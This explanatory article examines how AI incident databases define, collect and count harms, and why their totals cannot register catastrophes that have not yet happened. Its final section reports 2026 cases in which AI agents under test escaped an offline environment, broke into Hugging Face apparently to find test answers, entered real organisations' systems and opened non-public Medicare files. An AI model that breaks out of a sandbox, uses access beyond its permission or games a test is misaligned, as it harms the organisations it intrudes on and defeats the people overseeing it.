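# Why AI incident counts cannot register catastrophes that have not yet happened

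## How AI incidents are defined and counted

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Editors, volunteers and, more recently, language models compile the entries, mostly from news reports. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The idea comes from aviation, where investigators have long kept shared records of crashes and close calls. Journalists and policy researchers cite the yearly totals, which have climbed steeply since 2022, as a gauge of how much damage AI is doing.

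Those totals figure in a disagreement about what should count as evidence. Many researchers who study the harms of present-day AI base their case on tallies and documented victims, such as Dutch families whom the state wrongly accused of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, or fans who sent money to a deepfake of a film star. Researchers in AI safety worry most about catastrophic harm, meaning mass death or very large economic loss from one event or chain of events. Incident lists have no entries for the outcomes they fear, such as a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help. The first group sees that absence as a reason for doubt. The second replies that a list of past events could not contain the first event of its kind. Which side is right depends in part on how an event gets onto the list.

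### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database defines an incident loosely, as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). The definition includes "alleged" because the editors work from press articles and legal filings and rarely know the technical facts. Editors decide most doubtful cases by whether somebody alleges that the event meets the stricter criteria (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, 2022). "Near harm" covers events that would have caused serious harm had one or a few more things gone wrong. Incident 8, for example, records Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

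The OECD drew its line in a different place. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm has to fall under one of four heads:

- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
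- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

AI incidents include events that cause psychological harm or damage a reputation. Training a model on copyrighted material can also count as an incident, even before anyone has used the model. An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so is a hazard. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards.

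Running the red light is therefore an incident in one collection and a hazard in the other. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count both harm events and near misses as incidents, as the AI Incident Database does. They also observed that, as of July 2025, the field had reached no consensus on the term.

The OECD text defines levels of severity for the worst events but sets no numerical thresholds. Perset and Aranda call an incident serious if it leads, among other things, to a death or to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious incident becomes a disaster if it disrupts a community or a society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. They adapted that test from the United Nations' disaster office and the Red Cross. It measures damage relative to the resources of those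 affected, so a disaster can be quite local. Safety researchers usually mean something larger by "catastrophe", and lawmakers have started to write that larger category into statute. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to only a handful of companies that build the most capable models, and requires them to report only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control.

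These schemes can record a catastrophe that has not happened only as a hazard. The OECD's "serious AI hazard" category allows for this, since it includes anything that could plausibly disrupt the functioning of a society. But a hazard tally counts published reports about danger. Its entries include no probabilities, and ten articles about a danger do not make it ten times as likely as a danger with one article.

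### Who keeps the records

McGregor (2020) set out the plan for the AI Incident Database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. He complained that companies kept making the same mistakes because the industry had no collective memory of its failures. One model for the database was the American aviation database, where investigators file their findings on accidents and on incidents, which are lesser events that raised the risk of an accident. For example, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, unless it burns someone, which makes it an accident. McGregor credited this practice with part of an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list of computer security flaws that then held 141,076 entries. It gives each flaw a number that everyone can cite, and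 McGregor wanted the same for AI failures.

The AI Incident Database followed the aviation model only in part. American law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents, but nothing comparable covered AI. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, the database represents "public incidents", those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. It excluded hypothetical cases. A research assistant, Sam Yoon, started from links that two earlier list-keepers had gathered, searched Google for key words in them, and opened the promising results on the first three pages.

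It was unclear from the start what counted as an AI incident. Incident 3 covers the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, which killed hundreds of people, and McGregor noted that people disagreed about how far technology or human error was to blame. A reader who does not consider flight-control software AI would exclude the entry. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, its editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules because there is no settled definition of AI.

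By 2022, the database had a backlog of reports that described a danger but no harmful event. Examples from McGregor and colleagues include a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that could supposedly press charges with 97% accuracy, and a demonstration that small changes to a street sign can fool an image-recognition system. Nobody had yet come to harm from either. The editors created a second category for such reports, the "issue", an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". Facial recognition at checkpoints that Israeli forces ran for Palestinians was harder to classify. McGregor and colleagues recount that the database received at least nine reports about it, which the editors held back until someone could point to a known misidentification. But one could equally argue that the system's existence already infringed people's privacy, in which case the harm had occurred on the first day. Paeth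 and colleagues later planned to align "issues" with the OECD's "hazards".

The OECD's monitor is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, against 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The monitor's filters let through trend pieces and general accounts of a problem, and they often split one event into several entries, so its higher count does not mean that it catches six times as much harm. The series is also not uniform over time, because the monitor used a different method before November 2024, according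 to the OECD's *Event Registry data* page. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats the data as patterns of media coverage, which seems the right way to read them.

Two other collections come up often. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) indexes much the same kind of public report by its own methods, and also includes controversies. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the AI Incident Database's records by type of risk, cause and harm, so its charts are not independent evidence for that database's totals.

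### From event to entry

According to Mengesha and colleagues, if a lender in a country where few people speak English used a credit-scoring model that marked down everyone from certain postcodes, the harm would have little chance of reaching an incident database.

Before a harm is counted as an AI incident, someone has to notice it and attribute it to an AI system, and a record of it has to survive and reach someone with a motive to publish it. For example, a lender's model might wrongly refuse many applicants. Each applicant sees a single refusal, which looks like ordinary bad luck, and cannot attribute it to AI without knowing that software scored the form. If no applicant can afford to sue and no journalist takes up the story, the lender may eventually replace the model without anyone having identified the pattern. By contrast, when an American chatbot produces something shocking on a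 slow news day, the incident passes through all these stages within hours.

Even a published incident may go uncounted, because the AI Incident Database depends on people who send in reports. By 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Mengesha and colleagues learned from the database that most contributors submit articles they happen to come across. Coverage therefore depends on what a fairly small group of people reads, and also on where the editors choose to look. In early 2026, one editor described concentrated searches of Balkan and southeastern European news for incidents the database had missed (AI Incident Database, 2026). Any increase in entries from that region may be due entirely to these searches.

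The editors then decide whether the event fits the definition. Causation is the hard part, because an AI system caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Paeth and colleagues doubt that anyone can always establish this, even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

Merging rules determine how many entries an accepted harm produces. The database files all reports about one event under one number. McGregor and colleagues introduced the "variant" for repeats with the same causes, similar harms and the same system, because editors could not write up thousands of bad chatbot answers one at a time. The Dutch benefits scandal harmed a great many families over a period with no clear start or end, and the database files it as one incident. Incident 711 concerns a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. The OECD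 monitor, by contrast, can count one event more than once. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit that revives a story months later can appear as a new event. Some entries contain hundreds of instances of a harm and others only one, so they cannot be added up as equal units.

An incident can take years to enter a database. In mid-September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed Incident 1690, about a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife. The local news report dates from October 2022. The page also showed Incident 1691, a knife attack on three five-year-old boys in Zürich in October 2024. The attack was widely known at the time, and the delay came in connecting it to AI. That connection rests on an allegation in the indictment that the attacker had used ChatGPT in his planning.

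### The totals

The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. It recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). The same survey reports that the OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, with a six-month average of 326. The OECD monitor's count for that month exceeds the AI Incident Database's count for all of 2025, mostly because the two gather and merge their material differently.

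TechRound (2026) reported an analysis by the news outlet Cybernews that found 346 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, sixteen fewer than Stanford HAI's 362. The two counts probably differ because they were made on different dates. The database's editors keep adding incidents to past years, and Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that its totals may differ from the current ones for that reason. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database gained 108 new incident IDs from November 2025 through January 2026, some of them for older events, including one from 2020. A count made soon after New Year would miss any incidents the editors had not yet processed. For the same reason, the figure of 362 will probably grow, and the count for the most recent year in any such chart is provisional.

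There is no total for the whole of 2026 yet, but incident numbers give some idea of the pace. The highest number rose from 1361 at the end of January to 1697 by 19 September, an increase of 336 in about seven and a half months. That is roughly 44 a month, up from 36 a month in the preceding quarter. However, incidents are numbered in the order they are entered, so this rate measures how fast editors and contributors worked, and some of the 336 events are years old.

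Deepfakes and fraud make up much of the incident totals. Of the 346 incidents in the Cybernews analysis, 179 involved deepfakes. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents. In its category for malicious use, 329 of 426 incidents are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Only 2% of incidents in the tracker occurred before an AI system was deployed, which is when some of the accidents that worry safety researchers would happen. TIME reported from the tracker that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025 while the overall figure rose. A steep rise made up largely of deepfake fraud is good evidence about that kind of fraud, but it is little evidence for or against the possibility that an AI system might help someone build a weapon.

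### Three quantities in one number

Even for fraud, a rising count does not show that AI systems are becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes at least three things. One is exposure, which they define as "the opportunity for harm to occur": the number of uses, users, miles or conversations in which the harm could have come about. Another is the frequency of harm per unit of exposure, which is what most people mean when they ask how dangerous something is. The third is the chance that a harm, once it has occurred, makes it through all the stages from detection to entry. Multiplied together, they give the number of entries one should expect:

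recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance of being recorded

Incident counts can rise even when each use of a system becomes less likely to cause harm. In a hypothetical first year, people use a system one million times, one use in 1,000 causes harm, and 1% of those harms reach the database, which records 10 incidents. In the second year, use triples, the developer halves the rate of harm, and closer attention from journalists doubles the share of harms that reach the database. The database then records 30 incidents.

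| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | × 3 |
| Harm per use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | × ½ |
| Harms that occur | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Share of harms recorded | 1% | 2% | × 2 |
| Entries in the database | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

The count triples while each use becomes half as dangerous. Total harm rises by half, so a reader of the 30 entries would be right to conclude that more people were getting hurt, but the threefold rise greatly exaggerates the increase. The count can also fall while harm rises. If use stays at one million, harm per use doubles to 1 in 500 and the share recorded falls to a quarter of 1%, the database gains five entries instead of ten, and the product appears to be getting safer when it is becoming more dangerous.

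Recorded incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, a factor of about 1.55. If the use of AI tripled over that period and the chance of recording an incident stayed the same, harm per use fell by nearly half. If use grew by only half, harm per use hardly changed. If contributors and journalists became 50% more likely to catch an incident, that alone would account for nearly all of the rise. The count alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because use, harm per use and the chance of recording are all unknown. Aviation avoids this problem because somebody counts passenger miles, but for most kinds of AI harm there is no public figure for exposure.

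Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged American users who discussed suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Using OpenAI's published statistics, web-traffic shares and user numbers, they estimated that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024, and in about 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The rate of bad responses thus fell from 60% to about a third, even as their number grew. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025, a sixfold increase, but only six of those twelve were individual cases, and the rest were safety tests and composite stories.

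The estimate is shaky, as the paper acknowledges. It applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot and every age group, although many of the best-known deaths involve teenagers, and the character-based companion apps popular with teenagers may behave quite differently from ChatGPT. A simulation that allowed for such errors gave a weight of 58.6% to "more use, less harm per use", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to the possibility that harm per use was rising. These results lean towards improvement but do not establish it. They are still a better basis for an answer than the sixfold rise in matching entries.

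The method did worse with deliberate harm. The same researchers could not reach any classification for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not declare their attempts and failed attacks mostly go unreported. Fraud and impersonation make up much of the AI Incident Database, so for a large share of its entries nobody can yet say whether the growth comes from more attempts, more successful attempts or closer attention.

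### What the counts are good for

These weaknesses don't affect the simplest use of an incident record, which is to show that a harm is real. One well-documented case is enough to show that a chatbot can play a part in a death, or that thieves can use a deepfake to empty a bank account, however many similar cases the database missed. The documentation matters because entries record allegations, and a court judgment supports an allegation better than a single news story does.

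The records also give people cases to learn from, which was McGregor's original purpose. He imagined a product manager working on a recommendation system for children who discovers that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate videos. He also imagined a risk officer at a social network, about to launch automatic translation, who reads that a man was arrested because his "good morning" post was mistranslated as "attack them." An engineer of self-driving cars might learn that a camera system in China shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. In each example, the reader is trying to prevent a repetition. For that purpose, a collection does not have to be complete or representative, but it does need to contain something similar to what the reader is about to build.

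Finally, Mengesha and colleagues treat the database counts as a hard lower bound, because the true amount of harm cannot be smaller than the amount on record. Researchers first have to remove duplicates and composite stories. In the self-harm study, doing so reduced the OECD monitor's 77 matches for 2025 to three individual cases. The lower bound is then fairly dependable, and for common harms such as fraud it is already high enough to justify action. Estimating how far the true figure lies above it takes other kinds of data. For a kind of harm that has never occurred, the lower bound is zero, which is compatible with any estimate of the risk.

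## How much harm the incident databases miss

Incident databases probably record far fewer cases of chatbots mishandling self-harm than actually occur. Mengesha and colleagues compared the number of matching database entries with estimates of how many American conversations involved a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. There were two entries for an estimated 2.4 million such conversations in 2024, and twelve for an estimated 4 million in 2025. That is one entry per 1.2 million conversations in 2024 and one per about 330,000 in 2025.

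These ratios do not measure underreporting, the gap between harms that occurred and harms that someone recorded, because they compare entries with conversations, which are different units. Both entries for 2024 concern suicides. If a distressed user gets a poor answer and nothing further happens, no newspaper will report it and no database editor could file it. Measuring underreporting would require comparing the entries with all the deaths and injuries in which a chatbot played a part, and nobody has that number.

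The twelve entries for 2025 also differ in how much harm each one covers. One is based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and another on a survey of chatbot characters that promote self-harm. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model add up the harm in all twelve, it returned a range of 10,014 to 110,025, nearly all of it from those two entries. Other subjects have the same problem. In its roundup for August to October 2025, the AI Incident Database (2025) assigns a single incident number to a hiring platform's security failure that reportedly exposed the data of around 64 million job applicants.

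### How the self-harm estimate works

There is no public count of these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number from other figures. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide and assumed that 18% live in the United States. To include other chatbots, they divided the result by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, which fell from about 75% to a little over 60%. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also published figures on how often its models gave "undesired" responses in such conversations. The table shows the calculation from these inputs for the first and last months.

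| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users per week, worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| American users of all chatbots per week | 34 million | 243 million |
| Of these, 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share of undesired responses | 60% | 8% |
| Bad conversations per week | 31,000 | 29,000 |

The weekly number of bad conversations was almost the same at the start and end of the period, although seven times as many people were using chatbots by the end, but it rose steeply in between. The estimate puts the share of undesired responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% from August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and 8% from October, when the company updated that model. If use grew in a straight line through 2025, bad conversations peaked at around 140,000 a week in July, and about four-fifths of the year's total occurred before August. The yearly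 totals show only that harm per conversation fell by nearly half while exposure tripled, and all of that fall comes from one company's new model. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a single period.

The share of undesired responses is the weakest part of the calculation. OpenAI measured it on "challenging" conversations about self-harm and suicide, but the estimate applies it to every conversation with signs of suicidal intent. Chatbots presumably do better in easier conversations, so 60% is probably too high. But models tend to get worse over long conversations, and several of the people whose deaths made the news had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. OpenAI also published some of the percentages only as graphs or relative improvements, so the inputs are approximate even for ChatGPT.

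The estimate also applies OpenAI's figures to its competitors, which is doubtful. OpenAI's release of a new model in August 2025 did not make Google's Gemini safer for people who confided in it. If the other chatbots had stayed at 60%, the total for 2025 would be over a million higher, though harm per conversation would still have fallen. The estimate also projects the 0.15%, a single figure from late 2025, back to January 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots and may have used them differently.

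The trend is therefore uncertain, but the scale is less so. Even if the true rate of bad responses were a tenth of the assumed rate, there would have been about 240,000 bad conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, far more than a database of news stories could capture.

### Crashes, arrests and data breaches

Self-driving cars allow a closer comparison because an official register exists. Since 2021, the American road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025 across all kinds of AI.

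The gap is wider still for Waymo, the largest American operator. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) traced 17 of the database's incidents from 2019 to mid-2026 to Waymo. The company accounts for 68% of reports in the official register. If that share held in 2024 and 2025, those two years alone would include more than 1,000 Waymo reports. The register has flaws too, since two companies can report the same crash and early reports are often incomplete. Most of its entries describe property damage, and few people would think to report minor damage to a public database, so the missing crashes are probably mild on average.

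The register can also be used to estimate crash rates, because companies publish the miles their cars drive. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles while the number of crashes nearly doubled.

Nobody has a complete list of wrongful arrests that followed a faulty face-recognition match. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented ten cases across eight states by the end of 2024, two of them from that year. Mengesha and colleagues' search of the AI Incident Database returned six entries for 2024, covering between 15 and 71 people. Estimating the true number requires knowing how often the police search for faces and how often a search leads to the wrong person. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches up to April 2023, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody keeps an inventory. With only a handful of known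 cases and tens of thousands of searches, Mengesha and colleagues declined to give a figure.

For data breaches, the number of cases the database misses depends on what counts as an AI harm. Mengesha and colleagues also looked for AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms and found two entries in the AI Incident Database for the year to October 2025, covering 11 to 42 breaches. Verizon's yearly survey lists 50 breaches at financial firms known to be that large and another 892 at firms of unknown size, but it does not record whether the attackers used AI. The researchers assume that nearly all sophisticated attackers now do, at least to write emails or fix code. On that assumption the database misses a great many cases, but it might miss very few if we count only attacks that would have failed without AI.

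### Company filings

Companies know about failures that journalists never hear of, so their documents might reveal some of the incidents that the databases miss. In the United States, listed companies must tell investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Two studies compared AI incidents with companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator.

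Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether known AI incidents later appeared in the filings of the companies involved. They began with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database and kept the 307 that they could match to one of 21 American listed companies. Alphabet and Meta accounted for over half of these incidents. For each incident, they searched a year of the company's annual, quarterly and event-driven reports. The company described the incident itself in four cases, or 1.3%, and mentioned only a resulting lawsuit or investigation in three more. For 278 incidents they found general language about the same sort of technology or harm, and for 22 they found nothing related.

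Companies seem to disclose an incident in their filings when it causes them financial or legal trouble. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. Companies made no specific disclosure about any of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors or the 70 that involved misinformation or harmful content. To check their results, Chincholikar and Chawla read in full every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed. They found no missed disclosures, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a miss rate of up to 7%.

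Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) cite that study in *Whose Risks Count?* and ask the looser question of whether the company had warned investors about this *kind* of harm. They pooled 9,001 incidents from three databases and found 1,901 that involved a company with filings both before and after the event. They used language models, checked against human coders, to sort incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. This figure is much lower than Chincholikar and Chawla's 98% because a vague sentence about flawed algorithms is enough for a match. When Allmendinger and colleagues counted only incidents that the company itself reported, they found 33 of 1,901, or 1.7%, close to the 1.3% in the earlier study.

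General warnings about AI have become common in company filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which covers more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. But these warnings rarely follow an incident at the company itself. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Most of the 972 came in a wave after the release of ChatGPT.

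An investor could not reconstruct the known incidents from the filings. An incident's absence from them does not mean that it caused no harm, since every incident in both studies was already public, or that the company hid it or broke the law. No American rule required companies to report AI incidents to investors in this period, and a misleading answer from a search engine may be trivial to a company of Alphabet's size. A company may also have discussed an incident in a press release or an earnings call, which neither study searched.

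Neither study can show how many incidents the databases miss, because both started from the databases. Securities filings are unlikely to supply the missing cases, because OpenAI, which does not file with the SEC, appears in more of the pooled incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, also found that the developers and users of AI systems report too little.

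### What drug safety has measured

Medical researchers have studied underreporting for decades. Doctors, patients and companies can report a suspected side effect to the authorities, and most countries rely on these spontaneous reports once a drug is on sale. Unlike with AI, researchers can also go into a hospital, examine the patients and count the side effects themselves. The underreporting rate is the share of those cases that never reached the authorities.

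The share of adverse drug reactions that goes unreported is usually high. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a 2006 systematic review by Hazell and Shakir found underreporting rates as high as 94% when it compared spontaneous reports with monitoring in hospitals and general practices. At that rate, only six in every 100 reactions are reported, and the true number is about 17 times the number of reports. A more recent paper, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, cites a 2006 estimate that people report only 5% to 10% of reactions, which would make the true number 10 to 20 times the number of reports. The paper also describes the extent of underreporting as unknown.

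The hospital review's reporting figures differ a great deal among several severe reactions, even though one might expect doctors to report the worst ones more reliably.

| Reaction | Cases found | Share reported | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis (life-threatening loss of skin), Canada, six years | 674 | 4% | 25 |
| Severe allergic shock, drugs other than antimicrobials | 80 | 47.5% | 2.1 |
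| Severe skin reactions, one Australian centre | 81 | 71.6% | 1.4 |

The Canadian and Australian figures concern similar conditions, yet the Canadian multiplier is about 18 times the Australian one. The Canadian study covered a whole country, while a single centre whose staff take an interest in these reactions may report far more of them than an average hospital. Applying the Australian multiplier to Canada would have given about 38 cases instead of 674.

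The reporting rate also changes over time. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists influences such as the severity of the reaction, how long the drug has been on the market, who makes the report, media attention and changes in the law, and describes their effects as impossible to separate. European reports rose after new legislation took effect in 2012, and the growth seems to have come mainly from patients reporting minor complaints. A multiplier calculated in 2010 to correct for unreported cases would therefore exaggerate the harm in 2020.

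Researchers therefore prefer to measure underreporting for one drug at a time. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, did so for a glaucoma medicine and a brand of artificial tears. They compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively followed patients. For AI, researchers could draw a random sample of conversations, loan decisions or arrests, check each for harm, and compare the rate of harm with the rate in the database. OpenAI's 0.15% comes from something like the sampling and checking steps, and only the company could have produced it.

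Nobody has a comparable multiplier for AI incidents in general, and the drug figures suggest that none exists. Counts of fatal self-driving crashes probably need almost no correction, while counts of bad advice from chatbots may need an enormous one.

### Estimating a total from two lists

When no complete count exists, statisticians can sometimes estimate a total from two incomplete ones. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, makes a second catch, and works out the size of the population from the share of marked fish in the second catch. With two databases, A and B, the formula is:

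estimated total = entries in A × entries in B ÷ entries in both

Suppose database A holds 200 incidents, database B holds 150, and 30 appear in both. A contains 30 of B's 150 incidents, or one in five. If B's incidents are a fair sample of all incidents, A contains about one in five of all incidents, so the total is about 1,000 (200 × 150 ÷ 30). The two databases together hold 320 different incidents, so about 680 are missing from both.

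The calculation assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an incident in A is no more or less likely than any other to appear in B. Databases that draw on the same news break this assumption. Suppose there are again 1,000 incidents, but newspapers cover only 300 of them and both databases work from newspapers. A finds 200 of the 300 and B finds 150. B has half of the incidents the newspapers covered, so it will have about half of A's incidents, or 100. The formula now gives 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300, which is the number of incidents in the newspapers and excludes the other 700.

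The real databases look more like this second case. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources. Allmendinger and colleagues could join records from different collections partly because the records linked to the same article. A large overlap between such lists may make the record look nearly complete when both lists contain only what the same newspapers reported.

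Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the OECD monitor splits an event into several entries and a researcher fails to recognise them as one incident, A and B look larger than they are and the overlap looks smaller, so the estimate is too high. A trustworthy estimate needs careful matching and a second list drawn from a different kind of source, such as hospital admissions, court records, public surveys or companies' internal logs.

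### Which harms go missing

The databases undercount harms and also distort their proportions, because some harms are much more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an entry, from detection to the database's own definition of an incident. Differences in the chance of passing each filter compound. A harm with a 90% chance at each filter has a 53% chance of passing all six, while a harm with a 50% chance at each has less than a 2% chance. The first kind of harm would then appear 34 times as often as the second even if both were equally common.

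Sudden, dramatic events that clearly involve AI and happen to English-speaking people with the means to complain are the most likely to pass each filter. Slow harms spread thinly over many people are the least likely. Mengesha and colleagues place discrimination cases that surface through lawsuits between these extremes, along with terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for national security reasons.

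The tilt towards English partly reflects how much effort goes into searching for incidents in other languages. Early in 2026, the AI Incident Database added records of manipulated videos of Croatian public figures, including the footballer Luka Modrić, that dated from 2023 and 2024. The videos had been online for a year or more, and the database added them while one of its editors was searching that region's news. Searching can therefore recover some of the missing harms, but not those that no one has written down in any language.

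Workplace injuries show the difference. In December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The accident made the news and entered the databases. Software that sets a slightly faster pace for warehouse workers every month may injure more people, but each of them notices only a sore back, and reporters have no event to write about. Company filings add little information. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only eight of its 150 incidents, and its annual reports before and after the bear-repellent accident mention no harm from AI. Across all companies, 68 incidents involving inequality or job quality had no prior warning, and companies added one afterwards in only 14 cases.

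The filings underrepresent slow harms even more than the news does. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, erred or came under attack, but for only 2% of incidents that damaged the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. A crash leads to a lawsuit against a particular company, but no single reader can sue over a gradual decline in the quality of news. Combining the databases with filings would not make slow harms easier to see.

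Incident databases miss harms to children partly because these harms are private. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, yet they cannot separate minors from adults in their self-harm estimate. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists twelve incidents of synthetic sexual abuse for May to July 2026, some of which involve alleged abuse material depicting children. Families have good reasons to keep such cases out of the newspapers, and Mengesha and colleagues think non-consensual sexual deepfakes are now so widespread that surveys would measure them better than incident reports. Underreporting may itself vary with age, according to the German study of reactions to medicines in children and adolescents, so a correction derived from adults could mislead.

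Researchers who work on discrimination, labour or child safety have as much reason as anyone to distrust a low incident count. Rejected job applicants, for example, rarely learn why they were rejected, so having few complaints in the databases doesn't show that a company's hiring software is fair. Surveys or audits could show roughly how many cases the databases had missed.

### An undercount and a zero

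The databases record no cases of mass death from AI. Even if they hold only a small fraction of the harm from AI, correcting for underreporting cannot show that they missed any such cases. The correction multiplies the recorded count by some factor, and zero times any factor is zero, whether the factor is the 17 from drug safety or a million. Capture-recapture does not work either, because with no entries in A, none in B and none in both, its formula becomes zero divided by zero, which has no value.

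Poor reporting is also unlikely to explain why the databases contain no AI catastrophes. A bad loan decision goes unrecorded because nobody notices it or cares enough to publish it, but an event that killed a hundred thousand people would be front-page news within days. Investigators might overlook AI's role, for example if someone had used a chatbot to help design a pathogen and the outbreak looked natural. Still, even if every company, hospital and police force reported everything it knew, the databases would almost certainly contain no AI catastrophe. Zero is an accurate count so far, and it would be the most likely count whether the yearly chance of such an event were one in a hundred or one in a million.

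## AI agent incidents that surfaced late or fell below legal thresholds

Unlike a mass-casualty disaster, a break-in by an AI system can stay out of the news for months, and several did in 2026. The systems were agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, using software tools and often an internet connection. Nobody has reported a death or injury from these break-ins. They are mild versions of the loss of control that safety researchers fear, and enough dates are known to trace how they became public.

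### How the break-ins came to light

In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that should have had no route to the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing.

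Anthropic, which makes Claude, reviewed its past tests because of the Hugging Face incident and found three in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* (2026). Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* (2026) mentions a similar disclosure by Google. In Australia, OpenAI's agents got into a portal for Medicare statistics and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency that runs the portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* (2026).

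| Event | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Late July | 30 July |
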